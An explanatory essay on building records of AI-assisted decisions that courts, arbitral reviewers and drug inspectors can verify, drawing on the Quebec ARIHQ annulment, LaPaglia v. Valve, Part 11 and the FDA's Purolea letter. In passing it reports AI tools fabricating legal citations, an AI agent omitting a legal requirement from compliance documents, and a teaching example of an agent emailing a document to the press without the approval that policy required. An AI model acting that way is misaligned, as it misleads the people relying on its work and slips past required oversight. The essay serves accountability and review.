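# Records of AI-assisted decisions that a hostile outside reviewer can check

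## What it means for an outsider to check an AI-assisted decision

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person or body is answerable for and that an AI system contributed to, for example by summarising evidence, scoring a case, researching the law or drafting the text. An official makes such a decision when refusing a benefit after seeing a risk score, as does an arbitrator (a private judge whom the parties to a dispute appoint) who asks a chatbot for precedents. The decision record is everything that anyone kept about the decision: the inputs, the AI's outputs, what the people did, their reasons and the final text.

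Months or years later, an outsider who knows neither the people nor the system may open that record, and may want the decision overturned. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award eight months after it was issued because the arbitrator had relied on court decisions that an AI tool had made up, as Law360 reported in *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026).

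Special safeguards for automated decisions may not help someone challenging an AI-assisted one. Since 5 February 2026, people in the United Kingdom who face a significant decision made by a machine alone from personal data have had the right to information about it, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest it. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where the AI materially influenced the outcome. The challenger therefore relies heavily on the ordinary law of review and on the record. Whether the human involvement was meaningful is a question of fact, and much of the evidence will be in that same record.

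### The distant and hostile reader

An outsider usually checks a decision through enforcement review, regulatory inspection or appellate review. In enforcement review, a court examines an arbitral award when a party asks it to enforce the award or set it aside. In a regulatory inspection, a public authority examines the decision and can demand records and question staff. In appellate review, which includes judicial review of officials, a higher court or tribunal usually works only from the original decision-maker's record and reasons. These reviewers have very different powers, but a bad record can lead any of them to reject a decision. The blog Administrative Law Matters treats the Quebec case, a private arbitration, as a warning to anyone who adjudicates.

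An outside reviewer may be separated from a decision by place, profession or time. A court in one country may review an award made in another. The reviewer may also belong to a different profession from the people who made the decision. *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2025) cites Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, on the "technical illiteracy" that courts may bring to algorithms. And the reviewer comes late, perhaps after the office has replaced the software and the official has moved on. A colleague who was there can fill a gap in the file from memory, such as what a score of 7 meant at the time, but an outside reviewer has only the file.

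A hostile reviewer treats every gap in the record as evidence against the decision-maker, though not necessarily out of malice. The losing side's lawyer has a duty to look for gaps, and even a neutral judge will hear about each one.

A hostile outside reviewer applies a harsher standard than a careful auditor would. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for judging whether claims such as "a person approves every external email" are supported, contradicted or undecidable. If the records that would settle the claim have disappeared, the verdict is undecidable. The paper argues that reporting a breach would be a mistake, because the gap is "in the record and may not be in the world". That logic is surely right, but the paper leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle a claim. A hostile reader will say that the people who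 kept the records should bear it. A decision-maker who prepares for that response will also satisfy less hostile readers.

There is some evidence that this much suspicion is reasonable. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. In 87% of cases, the organisation automatically recorded information about its system. Sixteen per cent had found problems in their records, such as missing details or inconsistencies that nobody could reconcile, and 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues making mass changes to data to fit their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit.

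That last report is a single anecdote, and the whole survey relies on what volunteers from an online recruitment platform said about their own workplaces. A more important finding may be that, although most of these organisations keep records, only 11% had ever received a query or challenge about them from outside.

### Four questions

Whatever the route, the outsider needs to settle four things:

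1. Who decided?
2. On what material?
3. What did the AI contribute?
4. Is this the record as it stood at the time?

A signature on a decision does not establish who made it. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports that the court in the Quebec case held that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power". It can also be hard to establish what material the decision was based on. If an AI system condensed 400 pages into two and the official read only the summary, the decision was based on those two pages, regardless of what else the file contains. The AI's contribution can range from correcting a comma to supplying all of the reasoning.

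Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, offers a small invented case in which a reader can answer the first three questions easily. Three annotators vote on whether an item in a dataset should carry the label "medical device", and they split two to one. An AI model's suggested label agrees with the minority. A reviewer then settles the matter by applying a written labelling policy. The record names the reviewer as the decider. It lists the item's text, the three votes, the policy and the reviewer's note as material, and it keeps the model's suggestion as one more piece of evidence, which the reviewer did not adopt. (Brandes works with a finer list of ten questions, which also covers what the decision does *not* establish and where someone can challenge it.)

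Brandes then falsifies the record by changing both the dissenting vote and the model's dissent to agreement, which makes the decision unanimous. The false version differs from the true one in 15 values, but it reads just as well and passes all four automatic checks that Brandes wrote. To detect the change, someone would have to compare the record with the annotation platform's log, which the reviewer did not write.

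To answer the fourth question, the reader needs something from outside the record, because any procedure that looks only at the record must give the same result for a true record and a false one of the same form.

The timing of the reasons also matters. After-the-fact reasons, often written once a challenge has begun, may be accurate, but an outsider cannot tell an honest late explanation from a convenient one. Brandes notes that American courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted and treat later additions with suspicion.

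### Log, hash, signature, attestation

Four technical terms come up whenever someone tries to prove that a record is genuine.

A *log* is the part of a decision record that software writes automatically as events happen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as a record of the events occurring within an organisation's systems and networks. A log alone is a thin decision record because it lists events without the reasons for them. *Brain API* (2026), which describes software for controlling AI agents, reports a test in which its developers tried to answer six questions an auditor might ask afterwards, using only the record. The ordinary log of an admission checker, a program that accepts or rejects one proposed object at a time, was enough to answer two of the questions, while the fuller record from their own system was enough to answer all six. The developers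 chose the questions, so the test favours their design, but the gap is real enough, because an auditor can't learn anything about the alternatives from a line that reads "accepted".

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. A reader can compute the hash of the file in hand and compare it with the hash that someone noted at the time. The weak point is where the old hash has been sitting. An organisation that alters a file can compute a fresh hash in a moment, so the comparison is worth something only if the earlier value was out of its reach. (Designers also link hashes into chains and trees to protect whole logs.)

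A *digital signature* is a code showing that the holder of a particular secret key approved exactly this data. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US federal specification by Chen, Moody and colleagues, lists its uses as detecting unauthorised changes, authenticating the signer, and giving the recipient evidence to show a third party. The third use is the valuable one for an outsider. However, a signature is not evidence that the data is true. The reviewer in Brandes's example could sign the falsified record, and the signature would still verify.

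An *attestation* is a statement by a person, an auditor or a device that something about the record is true. For example, a clerk might certify that a bundle is a complete copy, or a chip might report which software was running. The reader then has to decide whether to believe the source, so a hostile reader will want to know who employs the clerk.

### How a record fails

When an outsider cannot settle one of the four questions, either nobody recorded the fact, someone recorded it but the other side can dispute the entry, or the entry is sound but the reviewer cannot see or understand it. These problems should be kept separate because fixing one does not fix the others.

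Facts go unrecorded even where the law requires a record. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content, and the platforms file those reasons in a public database. Brandes drew 25 real entries from 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts it relied on, which an automatic check for blank fields would accept. The sample is small, and a language model did the first coding, which Brandes checked. The entries still illustrate a general weakness of forms, which is that a compulsory field guarantees only that something is entered. If the platform holds no better record elsewhere, its staff can only reconstruct the reason after the fact.

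A disputed entry poses a different problem. In a teaching example from Zhao and colleagues, a firm's AI agent emails a document to a press address after a confirmation appears in its chat window. The agent's log contains that confirmation, under a named employee's account. But the firm's policy requires permission from a separate authorisation server, and the server's log contains none for this email. A reviewer can't tell from the agent's log whether a person approved the email, because the entry doesn't show what the account's owner understood, and the software that wrote it is part of the system under suspicion. More detail in the same log wouldn't help, but a second record might, if the agent and the team that runs it have no control over it.

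The remaining problem is getting access to the evidence. An expert witness in the litigation over South Wales Police's facial recognition could not say whether the system had a discriminatory effect, because the expert did not have the datasets. Alshehri attributes the non-disclosure to commercial confidentiality. In the litigation over Horizon, the accounting system behind the British Post Office scandal, the Post Office disclosed crucial documents very late, including many of its known-error logs. US campaigners have had a similar experience with Medicare, the public health insurer, which uses AI to evaluate requests for advance approval of certain treatments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the government in March 2026 for information about the programme and was still publishing new material in October. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems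 with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages that month.

Reviewers who get the documents may still be unable to understand them. Alshehri studied official reports, evidence and court cases on automated decisions in the UK and found that reviewers' lack of expertise was one of the three main obstacles, along with poor transparency and gaps in regulation. A court or claimant who cannot read the technical evidence has to find an expert who can, which adds cost and delay.

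In a 2022 British benefits appeal, *FO v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the department's submission to the tribunal lacked the original automated claim and the claimant's first commitment document. A tribunal in that position cannot tell from the submission whether a missing document never existed or is on a server that nobody searched, and a hostile reviewer will assume the worse of the two. A decision-maker therefore benefits from recording which documents exist and where they are, even when their contents must stay confidential.

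### Reviewability

Reviewability connects these questions. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses the term for designing and running a decision process so that people can later examine all of it. Those responsible keep technical and organisational records at every stage, from commissioning the AI system to investigating its effects.

The approach comes from English administrative law, under which courts review what officials do. Judges have long examined human decisions by looking at particular points in the process. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, an education secretary had ordered a council to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the correct question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. A court can assess both points from the evidence, without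 a theory of how a minister's brain forms opinions. Huq argues that the same duty to inquire should extend to an official's use of AI. Where the official relies substantially on a system's recommendation, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case.

For a reviewer, an AI-assisted decision starts well before the AI runs. If a benefits office scores claims for fraud risk, records from the commissioning stage would show why it wanted a score and what it told the supplier. Records from the building stage would show which past claims were used for training and how the system performed in tests. Records of the decision itself would include the claimant's data, the score, and what the official did after seeing it. Later records would cover complaints, audits and corrections. Chappidi and colleagues draw a useful distinction between records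 *about* a system, such as specifications and staff manuals, and records *from* it, which show how the system and the work around it actually ran. For example, a manual may require officials to check every score, but it doesn't prove that anyone checked this claimant's score.

Explaining a model's inner workings is a narrower task than checking a decision. It would show the claimant which features of the claim raised the score, but that bears on only one of the four questions, what the AI contributed. Suppose the office bought the tool to choose which claims to examine more closely, and officials gradually came to refuse every claim with a high score. Even a perfect explanation of the score would not reveal this fault, but comparing the commissioning papers with the officials' actions would. A reader can also catch an invented precedent by looking it up, without knowing how the model produced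 it.

Reviewability has limits as a guide. Cobbe, Lee and Singh focused on automated decisions about people, and they left the format of the records to future guidance. When a person makes the decision with an AI's help, the human part is the hardest to record. Software can automatically record the score and the minute the official opened it, but not why the official agreed with the score. Someone has to write that reason down before anyone challenges the decision.

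## Courts asked to enforce or annul an arbitral award

An arbitral award binds the parties much as a judgment does. The losing party can ask a court at the seat, the place whose law governs the arbitration, to annul the award. It can also wait until the winner asks a court to enforce the award, perhaps in another country where the loser has property, and object there. Either way, the court will consider only a short list of objections, which does not include ordinary mistakes of fact or law.

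### The permitted objections

For foreign awards the list is in Article V of the New York Convention, the 1958 treaty under which most countries enforce one another's awards. A court may refuse enforcement if the party resisting it proves one of these things:

- a party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid;
- the resisting party had no proper notice, or could not present its case;
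- the award decides matters that the parties did not submit to arbitration;
- the composition of the tribunal or the procedure departed from the parties' agreement or, where they had agreed nothing, from the law of the seat;
- the award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has annulled or suspended it.

The court can also refuse on its own initiative if local law does not allow arbitration of that kind of dispute, or if enforcement would violate the country's public policy. Many national annulment laws use nearly the same list of grounds, often taken from the UNCITRAL Model Law, a template statute from the United Nations' trade law commission.

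Article V doesn't mention AI, so a challenger must use an existing ground. The obvious candidate is Article V(1)(d), departure from the agreed procedure, because the challenger can argue that the parties chose a particular person to decide and AI decided instead. Lawyers disagree about how much AI use would justify that challenge. Maurer (2026), in *AI = Arbitrators' Intelligence*, warns that an award is at risk whenever arbitrators use AI for tasks relevant to the decision without every party's explicit consent. Courts have generally been more forgiving of procedural faults than this warning implies. According to *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog, most require a substantial defect or a causal link between the defect and the award, and some require the resisting party to show that the outcome would have been different.

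The court does not rehear the merits because the parties agreed to accept a private judge's answer. If courts corrected arbitrators' errors, every arbitration would become a preliminary step before a trial. Because the court doesn't review how the arbitrator weighed the testimony, it has little use for the testimony itself and usually works from the award, the arbitration agreement and the procedural file of notices, orders and submissions. It normally doesn't see the arbitrator's notes and drafts, partly because deliberations are secret. Of the four questions that an outsider needs to settle, the court is therefore mainly asking who decided, and it has to answer from a file that wasn't compiled for that purpose.

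### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

On 22 April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*. *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning. It was a domestic case under Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure, and the New York Convention did not apply. The German law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that the court's ground for annulment is similar to Article V(1)(d) of the Convention, so the judgment may persuade courts in Convention cases, though it does not bind them.

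Centre de Santé Osman, which housed adults on behalf of a public health authority, claimed about CAD 1,225,000 for empty beds. It said it had received nothing for places it had made available between August 2019 and July 2022. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under the governing agreement, Osman or its trade association (ARIHQ) then had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, but the association did not send one until 1 August 2024. The sole arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard half a day of argument about the deadline in July 2025. On 8 August he dismissed the claim as out of time, without deciding whether the authority owed the money.

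Osman and the association asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. They argued first that it was contrary to public policy, because Quebec's Civil Code forbids people to agree on their own limitation periods and the ordinary period for such a claim is three years. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. He held that an error of law does not justify annulment, even when the law is a rule of public policy, because the court considers whether the result is tolerable and does not review the reasoning. He added that the 90-day rule was a notice requirement, not a limitation period. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a 120-day notice clause in a construction case against the same objection.

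The other ground was that the arbitrator had not followed the arbitral procedure, because he had handed part of the decision to a generative AI tool. The evidence was in the award's footnotes. In his own analysis, the arbitrator relied on five authorities: an article by a legal scholar, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. Nobody could find the article. The reference numbers of the three court decisions led to cases on unrelated subjects. SOQUIJ, Quebec's legal information society, confirmed that the earlier arbitral award did not exist. A real decision with a similar reference involved a 30-day deadline set by the Labour Code, whereas the arbitrator had cited his authority for a deadline set by contract. The award cited other cases only when summarising the parties' arguments.

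The health authority replied that, without an expert witness, the court should not find that the arbitrator had used AI or that the cited legal authorities were fictitious. The judge disagreed, because the civil standard of proof is the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) and the claimants had met it by looking up the references.

The court reasoned that unchecked AI output was a breach of procedure because parties who select an arbitrator (here from a list of ten names) are entitled to that person's own decision. Writing reasons is part of deciding, because a judge who tries to justify a first impression sometimes discovers that it was wrong. The arbitrator's duty to keep deliberations secret supports the same conclusion, since it is meant to ensure that the award reflects only the arbitrator's opinion.

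The Quebec Superior Court still accepted the use of research assistants, clerks, translation, help with citations and consultation with colleagues, provided that the decision-maker remains responsible for the text. It saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool. The health authority cited immigration cases in which Canada's Federal Court had tolerated Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that displays applicants' files to officers. The judge distinguished those cases because the evidence in them showed that the officer, not the software, had made the decision. There was no comparable evidence that the arbitrator had made his own decision. The court wrote that he had "abdiqué à son rôle de revoir le résultat", or given up his role of reviewing the result.

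A breach must also be serious. The court considered how grave it was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the award. It found that the breach had probably affected the outcome in an important way, because all the legal support for the arbitrator's analysis was fictitious and a party could reasonably think that proper checking would have made him reconsider. The court annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose another arbitrator. It also said that minimal AI use, or use on a minor issue, might lead to a different result.

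Two steps in this reasoning are open to challenge. Five false references are good evidence that the arbitrator used a generative tool and very good evidence that he did not check its output, but weaker evidence that the tool did his reasoning. The judgment mentions no prompt, draft or software log that would show how he worked. The finding about the outcome is also generous to the claimants, because genuine authority on notice clauses might have led a careful arbitrator to the same answer, as the judge's own treatment of the public policy ground suggests. A court that required proof of a different outcome could have let the award stand.

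### The record the arbitrator did not have

The arbitrator later gave his account to Global Arbitration Review, a trade publication. According to Mayer Brown, he said he had drafted the award himself from his own assessment of the facts and the contract, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He said he trusted the tool and did not check the authorities it supplied.

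This may well be true, but he gave the account after the fact. To support it, he would have needed a complete draft, saved before he opened the tool, that contained the reasoning but not the authorities. He would also have needed the tool's log of the session, with his request, the answer and the time of each. Comparing the draft with the final award would have shown what the tool added.

He could have lodged a hash of the "earlier" draft with an arbitral institution on the day he finished it, to show that he wrote it before the challenge. He could also have obtained a copy of the session log from the tool's supplier.

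A dated draft would have helped the arbitrator a great deal on the question of delegation. The court inferred from the state of his footnotes that he had delegated his authority. The draft could have rebutted that inference by showing that he reached his conclusion before the tool contributed anything. The court itself listed help with citations as acceptable assistance.

It might still not have saved the award. He concedes that he checked nothing, and the award he signed cited nonexistent cases in which the Court of Appeal had supposedly confirmed that such clauses were valid. The claimants could still have argued that searching for real cases might have changed his mind, and no draft could disprove that. The argument would probably have shifted from delegation to failure to verify, making annulment less certain but still quite possible.

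The arbitrator might have been safer issuing the earlier draft unchanged. An award that reasoned from the contract alone would have given the challengers no false references to look up, and the court could not have reviewed his reading of the law. If he wanted to cite authorities, the most useful record would have been a list showing where and when he had opened each one, and he would have discovered the problem when he tried to make the first entry.

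### LaPaglia v. Valve

An American challenge from 2025 shows how hard the same allegation is to prove without false citations as evidence. John LaPaglia, a customer of the Steam video game store, brought an arbitration against its owner, Valve, over allegedly inflated prices. The arbitrator heard the claim together with those of 22 other people and rejected it in January 2025. LaPaglia then asked a federal court to vacate (annul) the award. He objected to the joint hearing and the exclusion of an expert report, and alleged that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI.

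His lawyer, Morrow (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, assembled four kinds of evidence for the AI allegation:

1. During a break, the arbitrator had said that he used ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club.
2. He had a trip to the Galápagos coming up and wanted to finish first. He issued the 29-page award 15 days after the last brief, over Christmas and New Year, following a ten-day hearing with a 2,000-page transcript.
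3. The award contained statements, without citations, that the petition said were nowhere in the evidence. One was that Roblox, a children's gaming platform, had succeeded with "horror elements".
4. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI wrote the Roblox paragraph, and it replied that the awkward and repetitive phrasing suggested AI.

The uncited statements are the strongest of this evidence because a court could compare them with the transcript. But a person can also add half-remembered facts without any software, and if the parties had no chance to answer those facts, the complaint would be much the same either way. The speed of the award and the remark about the aviation club show only that the arbitrator had a motive to use the tool and knew how. ChatGPT's opinion has almost no value as evidence, because it had no information about how the paragraph was written and people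 often write clumsily too.

Valve mocked the reliance on ChatGPT. It also told the court that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's counsel in the arbitration over AI-fabricated citations, and that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that did not contain it. *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, traces the quotation to an annotation printed with the old report.

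On 9 December 2025, the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI. The court found that it lacked subject-matter jurisdiction, the power to hear that kind of case. The Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction over such petitions, and this one raised no other question of federal law. Federal courts can also hear disputes between citizens of different states, but only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and the arbitrator had awarded zero. Valve had meanwhile asked a Washington state court to confirm the award, and according to Valve that court did so on 30 June 2025.

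A challenger can prove its case without false citations if it has a text to compare with the award. In *DJP v DJO* (2025), which did not involve AI, Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the annulment of an award because its author had copied nearly half of it, almost word for word, from earlier awards. Lim, D'Costa and Campbell explain in *Arbitration* that the copying came to light because one respondent was a party to all the awards and could compare them. A party who suspects that an arbitrator has adopted a chatbot's draft does not have that draft to compare with the award.

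Simson (2026) asks in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI if the award contained no obvious hallucinations. Jeffrey Hamera, a practitioner quoted there, calls the Quebec case "kind of an anomaly" because the arbitrator did not follow current practice in checking citations. If he is right, later challengers will more often be in LaPaglia's position, with suspicions but no access to drafts or logs.

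Even so, more challenges are likely. Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026), a midyear report, lists a rise in challenges to awards among the trends practitioners link to AI. The law firm Noerr expects that a German court would probably treat an award like the Quebec one similarly, whether the arbitration was seated in Germany or the winner sought to enforce a foreign award there.

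### England and France

The same facts would meet different tests in London and Paris. Mayer Brown sets out how existing law might apply in each.

In England, section 68 of the Arbitration Act 1996 allows a challenge for serious irregularity that causes substantial injustice. If a party knowingly gave the tribunal invented authorities, the challenger could allege fraud, which requires cogent evidence of deliberate deception. If the tribunal introduced them, the complaint would be unfairness, because the parties never had a chance to respond. In *P v D* (2019) the High Court set aside an award that rested on a finding nobody had put to the relevant witness. The challenger must also show that the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity. On the Quebec facts, the winning side would argue that the genuine appeal ruling on notice clauses would have led to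 the same result.

Under section 73, a party that takes part in an arbitration without objecting loses any objection it could have discovered with reasonable diligence. Since checking a citation takes minutes, a party that fails to notice its opponent's fictitious case during the arbitration may be unable to complain about it later. Mayer Brown considers that this bar cannot apply when the tribunal first introduces the false authority in the final award. A court may therefore need to know who introduced each authority and when. The procedural file shows this for the parties' submissions, but it normally contains nothing about the arbitrator's private research.

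French law comes closer to testing directly whether a human decided the case. Article 1450 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person to serve as arbitrator. Article 1520 allows annulment when the tribunal has not complied with its mandate, and Mayer Brown argues that this would cover an award that an arbitrator signed but AI decided. Article 1520 also allows annulment if the tribunal relied on decisive AI-generated material that the parties had no opportunity to debate, and it includes a public policy ground that might extend to procedural fraud.

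The difference affects which record would be most useful. A dated draft in the arbitrator's own words would be central to a French argument about the mandate, but in England it might matter more as evidence that the invented authorities made no difference to the result.

### Consent, disclosure and the AI arbitrator

Parties can also agree to let an AI system do much of an arbitrator's work. By November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) had deployed what the law firm Mayer Brown describes as the first AI arbitrator from a major arbitral institution. Its safeguards include the parties' consent, a defined scope and mandatory human review.

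Parties who agreed to an AI arbitrator would have little basis under Article V(1)(d) for objecting to its use. But the safeguards are also part of the procedure they agreed to, so omitting the human review would depart from it. To defend such an award, the winner would need the signed consent, the terms that fixed the scope, the AI's draft as the human reviewer received it, and the reviewer's changes. If the reviewer changed nothing, the winner would also need some evidence of what the reviewer did with the draft. In France, consent might not overcome the rule that an arbitrator must be a natural person.

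Ordinary arbitrators who use AI are subject to a patchwork of guidance. Mayer Brown lists guidelines from the AAA-ICDR, the arbitral institutions in Stockholm and Vienna, China's CIETAC and the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC). A&O Shearman (2026) adds South Korea's KCAB and its 2026 rules. The American provider JAMS had issued guidelines only for disputes about AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, although it sells an AI transcription service.

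In *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, published by SVAMC, Reynolds briefly advises arbitrators to keep the reasoning, findings and final language their own, to verify every citation and fact, and to disclose AI tools that "materially assist in drafting".

The word "materially" leaves arbitrators to decide whether to disclose, even though their own conduct may later be in question. The Quebec arbitrator believed that the tool had not altered the substance of his reasoning, so he might honestly have concluded that he had nothing to disclose. The court found that the authorities the tool supplied were the core of that reasoning. It would be safer for arbitrators to disclose the name of the tool and the task ("I will use X to search for case law") and let the parties judge whether it matters. The parties could then object before the award, while the arbitrator can still change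 course. In England, a party that stayed silent might find it hard to raise the point afterwards. Disclosure is still only the arbitrator's word, and a court that doubts it will also want the drafts and session logs.

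## Inspectors who can demand the records

An inspector can usually demand records on the spot, while a court that doubts an arbitrator's account can seldom obtain the equivalent drafts and session logs behind an award. The inspector chooses which files to pull, so the organisation can't hand over only its best work. The inspector can also find the person who signed a file and ask what the signature meant. If a factory owner delays, denies or limits an inspection, American drug law treats the factory's drugs as "adulterated", and nobody may lawfully sell them across state lines.

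When a document is missing, a court has to work out what probably happened, but an inspector can report the absence as a violation if the rules required the document, without determining what happened. The uncertainty left by an incomplete record therefore counts against a drug manufacturer, even if every tablet was sound.

Inspectors can also look at the whole system, which matters because some errors only show up across many decisions. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes such an error in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A European drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations (departures from its manufacturing procedures), and its quality team approved each rating. Every rating looked reasonable on its own. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that one site's deviations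 had always been rated medium or low. That site did packaging, and some of its deviations should have been rated high. The tool had learned from a different site that made sterile products, and it gave lower ratings when words such as "sterile" were missing. A judge hearing a dispute about one of the packaging site's deviations would have seen a plausible rating and a human approval.

### Records in a medicines factory

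Few industries have record-keeping rules as detailed as those for making medicines. Testing a tablet usually destroys it, so a factory can test only a sample, and a regulator has to infer the quality of the rest from the factory's production records.

Inspectors use the acronym ALCOA for what they expect of that record: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. An attributable entry identifies who or what made it. If an AI agent works through an employee's login, the entry names the wrong author. A contemporaneous entry is made at the time of the work, so a technician who fills in yesterday's temperatures today breaks the rule even if the figures are right. An original record is the first capture of the information, or a true copy of it. A summary of a chatbot session would not qualify if the firm had deleted the session.

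For electronic records, the main American rules are in 21 CFR Part 11, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 1997. Software must write a secure, time-stamped audit trail, which is a log of each entry, change and deletion. A change must not hide the earlier value. The firm must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself, and FDA staff may read and copy it. (In 2003 the FDA announced that it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail clause, but other drug rules still require the underlying records.)

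An electronic signature under Part 11 must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. The stated meaning is useful when an AI system drafted the document, because it shows whether the signer claims to have written the document or approved it. The signature can be as simple as a user name and password, which makes it weaker than a digital signature. The firm must link the signature to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another record "by ordinary means".

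Part 11 offers only limited proof to a reader who assumes bad faith. An audit trail should reveal when a technician alters a result through the normal screens. It may not reveal when an administrator edits the database directly, because Part 11 does not require the firm to give a copy or a hash to anyone outside. Inspectors partly make up for this by asking who holds administrator rights, comparing the trail with the laboratory instrument's own memory, and interviewing the technician.

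European inspectors apply similar rules under Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* describes a revision of that annex that would strengthen the controls on audit trails, electronic signatures and security. The consultation also covered a new annex on AI.

### The Purolea warning letter

An American inspection has already led to a formal finding about AI-written records. The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter sent on 2 April 2026 to a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. FDA investigators visited the factory from 28 to 30 October 2025, and the firm told them it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had created drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which are the standing instructions for making each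 product.

A drug firm must have a quality unit, a person or group with authority to approve or reject what the factory does. The FDA found that Purolea had not checked that the AI-generated documents were accurate and complied with the manufacturing rules. It cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. The rule predates AI agents by decades and applies whether a person or an AI wrote the draft. The quality unit had also failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before the firm released its products.

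Purolea's violation was the missing review, so it would have broken the rule even if its specifications had been flawless. The letter does not identify any false statements in the AI-written documents. Unlike the Quebec claimants, the FDA did not have to show that the breach mattered.

The investigators also found that the firm had sold its drugs without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. The firm replied that it was unaware of this legal requirement because, in the words of the FDA's letter to the firm, its AI agent "never told you it was required". Reviewing the agent's documents line by line might not have revealed the problem, because the agent had left the requirement out and only a reviewer who already knew the rule would have noticed.

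Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI for work that the manufacturing rules cover, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The firm must also notify the FDA before it restarts and correct all the deficiencies. The FDA advised it to hire a qualified consultant to audit the entire operation. Such an audit seems more likely than document review to catch an agent's omissions.

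The FDA did not specify how Purolea should record the clearance. For master production records, existing rules already require one person to prepare and sign each record and a second to independently check and sign it. An owner who prompts an agent and signs the result has supplied at most the first signature. To convince an inspector, the file would also need the version the second person reviewed, the date, and preferably the corrections.

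The letter is limited evidence of how the FDA will treat AI. The firm would probably have received a warning letter anyway, because investigators saw insects and filth in its factory, and it had released products without testing them for microbes and sold unapproved drugs for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA learned about the AI agents from the firm, and a less candid owner might have said nothing. The inspector would then have needed a record of who drafted each document, which the FDA did not demand in its letter.

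### What draft Annex 22 would put on file

European regulators have drafted rules specifically for AI in medicines factories. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a group of national inspectorates, prepared *Annex 22* with the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The draft covers models in "critical" uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as a camera system that rejects cracked vials. The manufacturer must have the documentation available and review it, even if a supplier built the model.

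Several clauses concern the test that a model must pass before use. Where a firm splits its test data from a larger pool, clause 6.2 bars the model's developers from ever accessing the test portion. Access controls must protect the test data, an audit trail must log who opened or changed it, and no copies may exist elsewhere. Under clause 6.3, the firm must record which data it used for testing, when, and how many times. The count matters because a team that tries twenty versions on the same thousand vials and keeps the best will report an inflated score. An inspector can compare the count with the number of test reports and ask about any that are missing.

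Clause 7.4 requires the firm to retain the test documentation, the description of the model's intended use, the test data, the access records and, where relevant, the physical objects. An inspector could therefore ask the firm to rerun the test with the same cracked vials, which would not be possible if the firm had kept only a summary report.

Clause 8.1 calls for the system to record which features of the test data contributed to a classification, for example with a heat map over the image of a vial. Clause 9.1 calls for it to log the model's confidence score for each result, where applicable. Both clauses apply to testing, so neither guarantees that an inspector will find a record of why the system rejected a particular vial in routine use.

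Clause 10.1 puts the model under change control once it is in operation. The firm must document any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, evaluate whether the model needs retesting, and justify any decision not to retest. This would have helped at the packaging site, where people began using the tool before anyone had assessed it. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before it uses the tool at a site that was not in the training data.

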